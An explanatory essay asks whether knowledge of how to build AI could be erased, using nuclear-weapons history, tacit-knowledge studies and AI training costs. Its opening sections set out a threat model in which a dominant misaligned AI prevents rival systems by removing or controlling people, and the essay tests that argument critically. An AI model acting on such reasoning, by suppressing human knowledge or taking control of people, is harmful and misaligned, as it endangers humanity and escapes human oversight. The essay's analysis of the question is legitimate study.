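# Why knowledge of how to build AI cannot be erased once it is widespread

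## The argument and what it takes to build an AI system

Knowledge of how to build artificial intelligence (AI) is now spread across a great many papers, programs, trained models and people. A common view is that it can no longer be erased, just as people often say that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented. Some writers on AI risk draw an inference from this about an AI system that has become more powerful than humanity and is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend. Humans who had built one such system could build another, which might oppose the first. If the first AI wanted to prevent this, would destroying the machines and records be enough? Or would people start again from memory, so that the AI would have to remove or control them?

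The ingredients needed to build an AI system differ greatly in how easy they are to destroy and to replace.

### How developers make a model

Today's leading AI systems run on neural networks. A neural network is a very large mathematical function that passes data through many layers of simple units. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight, and a large network has billions of weights. A training program sets them by feeding the network examples, measuring how far its outputs miss the target, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this until the network performs well. A developer therefore needs to know how to set up and run this procedure, not how to set the weights by hand.

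*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides the work into stages. Developers first gather data, much of it from the internet, remove duplicates and harmful material, and put the rest into a format that the network can process. During pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training refines the result with hand-picked examples and with reinforcement learning, in which the training program rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. It needs less compute (the processing power used to train and run AI) than pre-training but much more human labour. Finally, developers combine the model with other software, such as filters, web access and a chat window, and release the product. Most leading models share one basic design,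 the transformer, which has a mechanism for identifying the most important parts of the input.

Companies keep many of the details of how they build AI systems secret, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, has published them for its Olmo 3 family of language models. It released the design, code, data, training logs and intermediate versions of the models along with the finished weights (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). The larger model has 32 billion weights. The team trained it on about 5.5 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) from web pages, academic papers and code, then on a much smaller selection rich in mathematics and programming, and then on long documents. Post-training then trained it to reason step by step before answering. The whole process took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 chips, a type of processor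 made by Nvidia. At $2 per chip per hour, that would cost about $2.75 million, excluding wages (the paper has 67 authors) and the earlier experiments on smaller models that the team used to work out its recipe.

The run had problems even after the recipe was settled. At the 1,960 tokens per second per chip that Ettinger and colleagues report, the main pre-training run should have used about 780,000 chip-hours. It used about 977,000, so roughly a fifth of the machine time went to crashes, restarts and other engineering trouble. In post-training, the team ran the same stages several times with different settings, because no one can yet predict from theory which settings will work. The team lost at least another day to instability in the last stage.

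Olmo 3 is in the middle of a very wide range. At the bottom is a teaching project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. *nanochat* (Willison, 2025) describes how the project's roughly 8,000 lines of code cover the whole process of making a small chatbot. Running the code for four hours on eight rented chips costs about $100 and produces a model that can hold a rudimentary conversation. Running it for twelve hours produces a model slightly better than GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

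Developing a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the companies that do it spend far more than that in a year. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent about $4.1 billion on training in 2025, out of total expenses that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, puts at about $9.7 billion. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, first. Its computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts, while the city of San Diego uses about 800 on average. Epoch AI (2025) estimates that a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) of data centre capacity typically costs $29 billion.

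### Knowledge and capacity

Knowing how to build AI is different from having the capacity to build it, which also requires chips, power, data, organisation, money and time. A baker whose bakery burns down loses the capacity to bake but still knows how. Someone who inherits a working bakery but has never made a loaf also lacks the capacity, because they don't have the knowledge. Destroying every data centre on Earth would leave AI developers in the first baker's position, without the capacity to build AI but still knowing how.

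The available figures suggest that much of the cost of developing AI is the cost of finding out what works. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about $500 million of it went to the final training runs of models the company released. The rest paid for trial runs at various scales, for generating artificial training data and for testing ideas, many of which came to nothing. Final runs also took a minority of this spending at two smaller Chinese companies, about 23 percent at MiniMax and 12 percent at Z.ai.

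A group that already knew what works could in principle skip the search and repeat the result for a fraction of the price. Denain and Wu looked for signs of this among companies that follow the leaders, but the evidence was inconclusive. MiniMax, which seems to have learned from its rivals' models, does put a larger share into final runs, but Z.ai hardly differs from OpenAI. Even so, survivors rebuilding after a disaster who remembered which ideas had succeeded would not have to pay for the failures again, though they would still have to find the chips for the final run.

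Finding them might take a long time or a short one. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. That pace depends on working chip factories, power stations and lenders, so we can't use it to estimate how fast people could rebuild if those were gone too.

### Kinds of knowledge and ways of losing it

Some kinds of knowledge survive better than others. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, distinguish explicit from tacit knowledge in their work on weapons designers. In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie defines explicit knowledge as information or instructions that people can put into words or symbols, and can therefore store, copy and hand on by impersonal means such as documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has fully put into that form, and perhaps nobody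 can. People pick it up by practice or from someone who already has it. The standard example is riding a bicycle. MacKenzie and Spinardi point out in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that most people can ride well enough but could hardly begin to explain how, and that no parent teaches a child to ride with a long list of instructions.

Tacit knowledge is different from secret knowledge. A soft-drink formula in a company safe is secret but explicit, so a photograph of it would be enough to reveal it. A violin teacher's sense of when a pupil is pressing too hard is tacit. The teacher isn't hiding it, but a photograph could not capture it. In AI, the code for a training run is explicit, while an experienced engineer's feel for whether a run that is going wrong needs a restart or just more time is probably tacit, at least until somebody manages to write it down.

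A carrier is anything that holds knowledge, such as a paper, a code file, a trained model or a person. Tearing up a cookbook destroys one carrier, but the recipe survives in every other copy and in the cooks who know it by heart. Carriers also differ in what they can hold. A paper holds only explicit knowledge, while a person can hold tacit knowledge as well. An open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and run, preserves the result of training but not necessarily the data and methods that produced it. It may also be able to explain much of the published literature on building AI, because such models are trained partly on that literature.

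A technology can drop out of use because knowledge of it is erased or because people abandon it. Knowledge is erased when no person or record preserves it, so anyone who wanted it would have to discover it again. A family sauce recipe is erased if the grandmother who made it dies without writing it down or teaching it to anybody. A technology is abandoned when people stop using it but knowledge of it survives. Engineers gave up the slide rule when pocket calculators arrived, but the manuals still exist, and a curious person can learn to use a slide rule in an afternoon. An opinion piece in Common Dreams makes the same point with Project Orion, a plan for a rocket propelled by a series of nuclear explosions, which people dropped without having to forget the idea.

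Uninvention is the partial loss of a technology. The term comes from MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, and applies when a technology's documents survive but its practitioners have died without training successors. Engineers would then have to invent part of the technology again, because so much tacit knowledge that was never in the diagrams has been lost. MacKenzie suggests that a gap of about two generations might be long enough for this to happen, but holds that widely stored explicit knowledge cannot disappear short of a social catastrophe.

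Reinvention is the recovery of a lost technology by new research, with or without records of the old one. Suppose the last player of a rare instrument dies and leaves behind the instrument and its sheet music. The art of playing it has been uninvented. A musician who later works out by trial and error how to play the tunes has reinvented the art, perhaps with quite different fingering. MacKenzie describes archaeologists who believe they have recovered the Stone Age skill of shaping flint tools, though no one can fully verify that they strike the stone as their ancestors did. Recovering a skill may also be no easier than acquiring it was the first time.

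### The argument in numbered steps

The argument from lasting knowledge to the control of people has four premises. A rival AI here means a later system, built by humans, that could oppose the already dominant one.

1. A dominant AI has reason to prevent rivals.
2. Knowledge of how to build AI survives as long as any adequate set of carriers does.
3. People with that knowledge can rebuild whatever else is missing.
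4. No measure cheaper than removing or controlling people would stop them.

Therefore, a dominant AI that means to prevent rivals must remove or control people.

Nate Soares gives premise 1 in *But why would the AI kill us?* as one reason for an AI to turn on humanity. We accept it here for the sake of argument, but the other three premises need testing.

The claim that knowledge survives as long as an adequate set of its carriers does is close to true by definition, if "adequate" means that people could use the set to build AI again without fresh discoveries. The dispute is over what the set has to contain. If papers and code are enough, adequate sets sit on a very large number of computers, and erasure would mean finding all of them. If building AI also takes a lot of tacit skill, the set has to include practised people. People would then be more important to the argument, and the knowledge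 would be more fragile, because skills fade without use and are lost when the people who have them die. In that case, an AI that denied humans large computers for two generations might bring about uninvention without deleting any documents.

Premise 3, on rebuilding, has a parallel in the debate over nuclear weapons. Carrigan (2007) warned in *Learning to build the bomb* that cutting off the supply of nuclear materials would not be sufficient, since people with the right knowledge can make more. Saying that they can make more leaves open how long it would take and how many people it would need. Knowing how to train a model does not include knowing how to make the chips or run the power grid that supplies them, so the premise has to cover that knowledge too. It also matters whether rebuilding takes five years or a hundred, because an AI that only needed a delay would have less reason to target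 the people who have the knowledge.

Premise 4 compares drawbacks, and its strength depends largely on what counts as control. The conclusion is fairly mild if it is enough to keep people out of a few chip factories, and most people's lives might then go on much as before. It is far more severe if control means governing what every person on Earth may do, and the premise then needs correspondingly strong evidence that nothing less would work.

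## The claim that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented

The claim that technical knowledge cannot be erased was common in the debate over nuclear weapons long before people applied it to AI. At a Kremlin banquet in March 1987, the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, argued in front of the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, that nuclear weapons exist and "the knowledge of how to make them cannot be ..." (Thatcher 1987, *Speech at Soviet Official Banquet*). She concluded that her government should keep its arsenal. The American writer Jonathan Schell had started from the same claim five years earlier and went on to propose that every country give up its nuclear weapons.

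### Schell's case for permanence

Schell (1982), in *The Fate of the Earth*, compared scientific knowledge with other things that people make. Buildings decay, institutions collapse, and a symphony is gone for good once the last copy of its score is lost. A lost scientific finding can be rediscovered, because matter and energy behave the same way everywhere and whatever the finding described is still there to examine. Schell pointed out that several scientists have often made the same discovery independently, while there is no record of several poets independently writing the same poem. Humanity has forgotten things before, but Schell knew of no way for a species to forget something on purpose.

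This reasoning works best for laws of nature. Any competent physicist with the right equipment could rediscover that some heavy atoms release energy when they split. A particular warhead also depends on many engineering decisions that physics does not determine, and a later team might make them differently or badly. AI similarly combines lasting mathematics with settings that developers found by trial and error.

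Schell also came close to the inference that a dominant AI would have to remove people. He wrote that the only means in sight to get rid of the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons was for humanity to destroy itself, and so "to remove the knowledge by removing the knower". He meant this as a bitter irony, since nuclear war threatened to do exactly that. But he didn't think that permanent knowledge kept people always seconds away from destruction, and he used an imaginary clock to explain why.

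The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has printed a "doomsday clock" since 1947 to show how close its editors think the world is to nuclear war. Schell imagined a companion clock showing how much time people could be sure they had left. In 1982 it would have stood at midnight, because an attack could come at any second. If governments stored every warhead away from its launcher, the clock would show the time needed to put the warheads back, and if they destroyed the weapons, the time needed to make new ones. Political arrangements that prevented rearmament for hundreds of years might justify setting it at decades or even centuries. Nobody could ever retire the clock, because people would still know how to make the weapons.

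Official plans for nuclear control had long restricted activities rather than knowledge. The American government's Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946 separated "dangerous" nuclear activities, which could lead to bombs, from "safe" civil ones. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Abolition Scenarios*, the report recommended creating an international Atomic Development Authority to control the dangerous activities, and either destroying the existing bombs or placing them under international control too.

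Later work on disarmament treats lasting knowledge as a problem to manage. *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons*, a study by the Carnegie Endowment think tank on how countries could disarm completely and safely, has a section on "residual know-how" and another on rebuilding weapons. Schell replied to it in *The Power of Abolition*, where he granted that nations' latent nuclear capacity "can never be entirely erased". He still wanted countries to commit to abolition, and to keep taking steps "below zero" after the last weapon was gone.

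### Opposite conclusions from the same claim

Thatcher's conclusion doesn't follow from lasting knowledge alone. Her banquet speech and an interview with the British broadcaster ITN supply the other steps, which make up an argument of roughly this form:

1. Knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons will outlast any disarmament agreement.
2. Countries that had disarmed could therefore make the weapons again.
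3. Conventional weapons have never been enough to prevent war, as two world wars showed.
4. If a war broke out between disarmed countries, Thatcher told ITN, "there would be a race to make them".
5. Existing nuclear arsenals have prevented both nuclear and conventional war in Europe.

Unless East and West come to trust each other far more, a world without nuclear weapons would be more dangerous than one with them.

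Nobody can rerun the Cold War without nuclear weapons to check whether the weapons kept the peace. A race to rebuild nuclear weapons is also much more frightening if the winner would gain a great deal. Defenders of nuclear arsenals usually think the winner would, because even a handful of weapons could give a country an enormous advantage over rivals that had none.

Schell made the ability to rebuild into a safeguard in his second book on the subject, *The Abolition* (1984). In an interview with the Library of America, *Martin J. Sherwin*, the historian of that name explains that Schell was answering complaints that his first book had offered no route to abolition. A reader named John Clarke set out the book's central idea in a letter to The New York Review of Books. With its unstated steps filled in, it runs as follows:

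1. Knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons, and the ability to produce them, will outlast any disarmament agreement.
2. A country that had disarmed could therefore rearm quickly, perhaps in about a month, if another country threatened it.
3. A country that broke the agreement would soon face rearmed opponents, so it would gain little.
4. Governments can foresee this, so the prospect of rearmament deters them from breaking the agreement.
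5. With no weapons ready to fire, an accident or a moment of panic could not start a nuclear war.

Therefore, countries can give up their nuclear weapons and still deter one another.

Schell expected countries to give up nuclear weapons in stages. The New Republic's *Nuclear Idealism, Nuclear Realism* lists the stages as a freeze on arsenals at their present size, then an agreement to abolish the weapons, then defences against missiles. The defences would presumably limit what a country that cheated could do with a few hidden warheads.

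Thatcher and Schell agree that the knowledge will last, but they disagree about what happens while people are turning it back into weapons, so a lot depends on how long that takes. Lord Zuckerman, a former chief scientific adviser to the British government, wrote in reply to Clarke in The New York Review of Books that the nuclear powers would not disarm. One of their reasons, he wrote, was that a country that had got rid of all its weapons could not possibly rearm in about a month. He did not say how long it would take. Schell also expected fear of international shame to restrain governments, but Roy McFarlane (1984), in a review of *The Abolition*, saw no sign in the recent military build-up that the superpowers cared about their moral standing.

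In a 2010 paper that examined rebuilding nuclear weapons, Christopher Ford of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, accepted that the knowledge cannot be erased. But he pointed out that knowing how to make some sort of nuclear weapon is very different from being able to reproduce a compact modern warhead that fits on a missile, Foreign Policy In Focus reports. Some experts told Ford that a workforce that had never built or tested the existing American designs might barely be able to rebuild them quickly and reliably. The cause would be the loss of unwritten skill that MacKenzie and Spinardi described.

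Slow rebuilding would weaken Schell's argument more than Thatcher's. It would slow the race she feared, but it would also favour a country that planned to cheat. That country could secretly keep its weapons designers in practice while its honest rivals let theirs retire, and the rivals might then need years to catch up. Schell's plan depends on all countries being able to rebuild at about the same speed.

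Thatcher later changed her mind about how to respond to the spread of knowledge. In Moscow she had relied on deterrence, but eleven years after the banquet she also wanted defences against missiles. In *Deterrence is Not Enough*, a speech given in Washington, Thatcher (1998) said that technical books and magazines in American shops and libraries contained the so-called secrets of missiles and weapons of mass destruction. Countries still needed skilled technicians and engineers, she added, but could get them by enrolling students at Western universities. Her view of the likely opponents had changed more than her view of the knowledge. She thought the Soviet leaders had been mostly cautious and fairly easy to read, and she did not expect the same of what she called rogue states.

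### The Nth Country Experiment

In spring 1964, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment to test how far people who had never worked on nuclear weapons could get using the open literature. The name refers to the unknown next country that might acquire the bomb. The National Security Archive (2025), which obtains and publishes government records, has compiled the surviving documents on how the experiment worked.

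The laboratory gave the job to two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The physicists had to produce a "credible" design for a weapon powerful enough that a few would noticeably change a small nation's foreign relations. They could use published literature, computers and unclassified technical support, but had to avoid all contact with classified information. The committee supervising them communicated with them only in writing, because the managers worried that an expert's raised eyebrows might give something away.

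The physicists did get some help from experts. When they wanted to know how a test would turn out, they gave an intermediary a detailed description of it, according to *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (Nautilus magazine, 2026). Weapons designers whose names they did not know calculated the result and sent it back. A real country starting from nothing would have had to get those answers itself.

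The laboratory had expected the work to take a year, but it took about three years part-time and ended with a "hypothetical test" of the final design in April 1967. Dobson and Selden then spent months briefing weapons laboratories, the Central Intelligence Agency and other parts of the government, without knowing whether their design would have worked. After their last briefing at Livermore, James Frank, an experienced weapons designer, told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb.

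That remark is weak evidence, since Dobson recalled it for a journalist more than thirty years later. *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, published by the historian Alex Wellerstein in 2012, discusses the laboratory's own summary report, from which government reviewers had cut most of the technical content. The report includes a critique by two laboratory scientists, whose more detailed calculations disagreed with some of the physicists' figures and who thought the physicists were too confident in their weapon's power. Wellerstein concluded that nobody outside the classified world knew whether the design was a success or a failure.

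Records since published by the National Security Archive make it more likely that the experiment succeeded. A State Department notice from the time describes the design as workable, and Frank introduced the briefings by saying that the experiment had succeeded. But reviewers removed the technical grounds for that conclusion, so outsiders have to rely on the laboratory's judgment.

The experiment also covered only the design. Dobson and Selden assumed that their imaginary country already had laboratories, explosives plants and workshops. According to an appendix, facilities to produce the fissile material (the substance whose atoms split to release the energy) would cost about $60 million, and running them would take several hundred people and about $10 million a year. Nobody built or tested the weapon. Wellerstein notes that a paper design is far from a finished bomb, and that American and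 Soviet designers got their confidence from thousands of test explosions.

The physicists also had advantages that most readers lack. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested that they could not, because these three were in the top quarter of American doctoral graduates in physics. The three had learned physics from working scientists at good universities, and they had a salary, a library and a computer. Unlike the scientists who built the first bombs, they also knew from the start that a bomb was possible.

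The experiment is fairly good evidence that talented people can work out a plausible design from public documents while the rest of science is still in place. It is much weaker evidence about a world that has lost its universities and factories. Nautilus takes it to show that the main barrier to a bomb is fissile material, and notes that only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Material is surely a large part of the reason, but many governments that could have built the bomb have chosen not to.

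### Technologies that people abandon

Ward Wilson, who campaigns against nuclear weapons, calls the claim that they cannot be uninvented "absolutely true" but "absolutely irrelevant" in a video for the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute. He argues that people never disinvent a technology but stop using it because something better comes along or because they realise it was a bad idea. In History News Network's *Can the Nuclear Genie Be Put Back In the Bottle?*, the psychologist David Barash likewise argues that nuclear weapons could disappear while people still remembered how to make them.

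Wilson and Barash both use the example of the penny-farthing, a bicycle with a huge front wheel and a tiny back one. It was popular in the 1870s and 1880s, though it was hard to ride and dangerous to fall off. Once manufacturers offered bicycles with wheels of equal size, riders had no reason to keep the old kind, and it fell out of use without anyone having to ban it or destroy its designs.

The hand mortar is a closer comparison because it was a weapon, a short gun with a wide barrel developed in the 1600s to fire grenades. Wilson's *How to Eliminate Nuclear Weapons* lists its many faults, including that the grenade could go off in the barrel or land among the soldiers who had fired it. Armies gave up hand mortars even though any ruler who wanted them could have had them. Wilson argues that nuclear weapons are also dangerous and not very useful, since they are too large and too messy for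 almost any military purpose. He expects that governments would give them up too if enough people came to agree.

Both examples are technologies that did their job badly. Barash also cites the matchlock, an early gun fired with a smouldering cord, which worked well enough that people wanted more of what it did. Soldiers abandoned it for better guns, so firearms remained in use. Drawings of matchlocks are harmless today because armies have something deadlier. A technology that stays useful to whoever has it may change form many times without disappearing.

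Unlike a penny-farthing, a nuclear weapon might become more attractive when everyone else gives theirs up, because its owner would then have no nuclear-armed rival. Wilson responds that experts estimate a country could secretly build no more than about 100 weapons, and that once it revealed them, the former nuclear powers would start rebuilding their own. He thinks most of them could do so within about six months, and perhaps in as little as 90 days, which would leave the country too little time to conquer the world.

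This is very close to Schell's argument, and it depends on people still knowing how to build the weapons. So the knowledge that Wilson calls irrelevant protects his disarmed world. His reply does establish that a technology will not necessarily stay in use just because people still know how to build it. It leaves open whether people will want to give the technology up, and a version of the argument published by Common Dreams includes the concession that it is not in itself much of a case against nuclear weapons.

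### How far the comparison applies to AI

People are unlikely to abandon AI as they abandoned the hand mortar, because businesses and individuals find it useful enough to pay for. A small company or a university can build a modest model without anyone's permission. Nine governments own all the world's nuclear weapons, so in principle a few leaders could agree to get rid of them. No similarly small group could end AI by agreement. If humans stopped building AI under a dominant system, they would probably still want it, but the system would have made building it impossible or far too costly.

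The two technologies also need different materials. A country can't make a nuclear weapon without fissile material, which is hard to produce and, as Wilson points out, leaves obvious traces. Inspectors can therefore concentrate on the material and ignore what people know. AI chips are also very hard to make, but companies sell them in large numbers for ordinary commercial work, and eight rented ones were enough for Karpathy's small chatbot. A system able to challenge a dominant AI would presumably need far more, so controlling large collections of chips might be almost as effective at preventing such a rival as controlling fissile material is at preventing nuclear weapons.

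Written knowledge of AI is much easier to get than written knowledge of nuclear weapons. American law treats nuclear weapon designs as secret from the moment someone creates them, and reviewers still withhold even the list of publications that Dobson and Selden read. Anyone can download the Olmo 3 files, and a group starting from them would be well ahead of three physicists searching a library for clues. The group could also train a small model and find out within hours whether its methods worked, while Dobson and Selden had to wait for someone to tell them. But frontier companies keep many of their methods secret, so a group that could rebuild Olmo 3 might still be unable to build a frontier model.

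In Schell's plan, lasting knowledge makes people safer because an aggressor could not stop all of them from rearming in time, whereas in the argument about AI it endangers them because it gives a dominant system a reason to act against them. Which of these holds depends on how long rebuilding takes and how quickly the opponent can find and stop it. Nuclear powers with their factories intact might need months to rearm. If people had lost their large data centres and chip factories, they would need years to build new ones, and a watchful AI would have all that time to notice.

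## How unwritten skill can be lost

The time people need to rebuild a technology depends partly on skills that nobody has written down. In the early 1970s, the British sociologist Harry Collins studied such skills by following physicists who were trying to copy a new laser.

The device was the TEA (transversely excited atmospheric) laser, which makes infrared light from carbon dioxide gas at ordinary air pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced the first one in 1970, and physicists elsewhere soon wanted their own. For *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins interviewed scientists at British laboratories that tried to build one. No laboratory succeeded from written sources alone. Every team that got a laser working had been in personal contact with people who had already built one. Talking to a go-between who knew about the laser but had never made one work was not enough, and some teams failed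 even after dealing directly with a successful builder.

Scientists sometimes held back details from competitors, but they also left out details that they didn't know were important. For example, early builders did not realise that the wires joining the laser's capacitors (which store electric charge) to its electrodes had to be short. A circuit diagram shows which parts to connect but not how long the wires should be, so someone working from one could easily make them too long. A visitor who copied the layout of a working laser could get the length right by accident.

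Once somebody had worked out that the wires had to be short, they could write that down in a single sentence. The laboratories Collins studied could also telephone or visit a successful builder, so his study doesn't cover the case where all the builders are dead. A team in that case would have to experiment until something worked, as the Canadians had done, though it would at least know that the laser was possible.

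### The evidence from nuclear weapons

MacKenzie and Spinardi asked whether nuclear weapons depend on unwritten skills. They drew on the history of Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that made the first atomic bombs, on interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories, and on the record of how the bomb spread to other countries.

When Los Alamos opened in 1943, its physicists already had the basic idea of the bomb and much of the nuclear physics. Some expected the rest to be simple. Eugene Wigner warned his friend Edward Teller not to join, because putting a bomb together would be "easy and obvious" once the nuclear material was available. The first plans called for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000.

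Some of that growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on the site, and physicists could write down some of the surprises as soon as they had measured them. But many of the hardest problems were practical, and physics did not solve them. The laboratory hired biologists, including an entomologist, because they were good at handling tiny samples. When the physicists' work on one problem became too formal and mathematical, they turned to Geoffrey Taylor, a British expert on fluid motion, whose intuition reportedly gave them most of their real understanding of it.

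By the late 1980s, nuclear weapons designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they told MacKenzie and Spinardi that unwritten skill had not become less important. Their programs left out major pieces of physics, and they considered a prediction pretty good if the measured power of an explosion came within 25 percent of it. Only experience taught them which parts of a program to trust. One designer had tried to put this knowledge into a secret textbook but failed because it was "too dynamic". A newcomer with a suitable background in physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One interviewee thought the whole United States had about fifty good designers.

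The factories needed this judgement too. Weapon parts often picked up small nicks and scratches, and scrapping every damaged part would have cost too much, so designers at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, had to decide which flaws mattered. In the late 1980s they handled 150 to 200 such questions a month for each type of weapon.

These witnesses had a motive to stress how much their experience mattered. Governments were discussing a permanent ban on nuclear tests, and designers who opposed it could argue that their skills would decline without testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the few laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of unwritten skill. The computer specialists did not deny it either, although they had more reason than anyone to say that the programs were good enough.

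The laboratories had also been through a short break, when the United States voluntarily paused weapons testing for three years from 1958. The designers still knew how to do their work, but they were becoming less aware of the limits of their knowledge. Some senior staff left, and the younger ones came to trust their calculations too much. A later test, meant to check how weapons age, showed that the designers had severely underestimated the effects of aging, which raised doubts about many of the weapons in the arsenal.

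If written knowledge were enough, countries that came later should have been able to build a bomb much faster than the Americans. MacKenzie and Spinardi's chronology shows that they took longer:

| Country | Programme began | First test | Years taken | Contact with earlier designers | Tried to copy an earlier bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
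| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No sign of it |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No | No |

The Soviet team had a detailed diagram and description of an American bomb, which the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed to Soviet intelligence. Its leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people to staff the team's design centre, and officials wondered why he needed so many. He eventually needed many times that number. Khariton later said that his scientists and engineers still had to do all the same calculations and experiments as the Americans.

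Britain also found the bomb hard to build, even though more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. After the war they wrote a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the American work. But they had not taken part in everything, and they often knew what a finished component should be like without knowing how to make it. Planners in 1944 had expected a British atomic research establishment to need fewer than 400 staff, including those working on reactors. By the start of 1952, more than 1,000 people were working on weapons alone. Pakistan reportedly received a complete design from China and still needed several years to master it.

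The dates don't show how much of the delay came from missing skill, because each country had to produce its own nuclear material as well as design a bomb, and some had far less money than the United States. Lack of contact with earlier designers didn't permanently stop anyone. The foreign programmes' first tests all seem to have succeeded, while Livermore's first two failed even though its staff could read the Los Alamos documents. But Livermore had deliberately tried something different, so its failures are not good evidence about copying.

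Later programmes could buy equipment and software that the first ones had to make. MacKenzie and Spinardi use Iraq to argue that such programmes still need skill. Iraq's programme seems to have begun in the mid-1970s. It had plenty of money, a thorough collection of published research, and specialised machines from Western companies, but it had no bomb by 1991. MacKenzie and Spinardi quote an assessment that attributes this to a "lack of skilled personnel". An Israeli air raid in 1981 also slowed the programme by putting Iraq's reactor out of action.

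MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if design work ceased and no new generation learned it from the old, nuclear weapons would have been uninvented "in an important (though qualified) sense". People could make them again, but would partly have to reinvent them. They suggest two generations as a long enough break, but this figure is an illustration and isn't based on any measurement of how fast skill fades.

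The qualifications are substantial. People would know the task was possible and could skip some of the approaches that the first builders had to pursue in parallel. They might also have useful experience from related work such as nuclear power. MacKenzie and Spinardi could not rule out that a group content with a crude weapon would need much less skill than the national programmes did. Some steps also seem to depend less on unwritten skill than others. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs made the move faster than it had.

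### Skill that changes with the work

Benjamin Sims, a sociologist who worked inside Los Alamos, reported in 2007 that the skill was spread over many specialties, whereas MacKenzie and Spinardi had concentrated on a small group of designers. He also argued that coordinating the specialists is itself a skill. If that is right, a laboratory could have a competent person in every post and still struggle because those people have never worked together on a complete weapon.

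An underground nuclear test requires coordinating many kinds of specialists. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) cites an analysis by Geoffrey Steeves of the US Air Force that lists 15 specialties needed for a single test, from nuclear chemistry to transport, security and drilling. Drilling companies and chemists are still easy to find, but Steeves argued that the United States no longer had the expertise to combine these specialties.

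Sims also found that tacit knowledge changes when people's work changes, and does not simply vanish. Work at the American laboratories changed after the Cold War. In June 1992 the government cancelled all orders for new nuclear weapons, and in September Congress ordered a halt to testing. In 1995 the Department of Energy formally adopted a programme for studying weapons without exploding them. The staff now had to judge computer simulations, laboratory experiments and the condition of ageing parts. Doing that well also takes experience, but a career spent on simulations develops a different skill from one spent on test explosions.

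In a later study, Sims and Christopher Henke described the new programme as a kind of repair. By Ritchie's summary of their account, the laboratories replaced equipment, reorganised their institutions, and gave people a new explanation of what the work was for. Sims and Henke found that just keeping the existing warheads in much the same state took great effort and massive investment.

All this happened in laboratories that never closed, where new staff could learn from old ones and the government paid for work that kept them busy. MacKenzie and Spinardi were considering a break in which nobody does or teaches the work. Skills that adapt while a laboratory stays open could still disappear if it closed for fifty years.

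### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a material in some American nuclear warheads. The government keeps its composition and purpose secret, but much of its production history is public because Fogbank delayed work on the W76, a warhead carried by submarines. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, investigated the delay.

According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the government made Fogbank in the 1980s and kept few records of how. The production plant closed in the 1990s, and workers later dismantled everything except a small pilot plant for making test quantities. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, began a programme to extend the life of the W76 and needed Fogbank again. By then almost all the staff who knew how to make it had retired or left.

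The NNSA recognised Fogbank as one of the programme's highest risks. It planned to open a new plant early enough for two years of practice, to learn from the pilot plant in the meantime, and to consider a substitute material. The new plant opened about a year late, partly because of a dispute over safety rules. The agency interrupted work at the pilot plant when it moved the money to other warheads. It also dropped the substitute because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again, although it had learned from an earlier warhead programme that this assumption is often wrong.

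In March 2007 the agency discovered problems with the final batches. It launched an emergency effort called "Code Blue", but finished the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late.

TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* summarises a 2009 Los Alamos account of the trouble with remaking Fogbank. Staff had reconstructed the process from historical records and used it in a modern plant, and their Fogbank came out purer than the original. But the warheads needed one of the old impurities, so the staff had to change the process to make the new material equally impure. A worker from the 1980s might have got the right result just by repeating the old routine, even if nobody knew why it worked. The people relying on records had to discover that the impurity mattered, much as laser builders had to discover that the length of their wires mattered.

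GAO put the extra cost at $69 million, not counting what the NNSA had always planned to spend on the new plant. The NNSA spent $22 million of this on fixing the production problems and $23 million on developing the substitute after all. The other $24 million kept the assembly plant on standby and its technicians in practice while they waited for Fogbank. The $69 million was about 2 percent of the $3.1 billion the NNSA then expected the W76 programme to cost.

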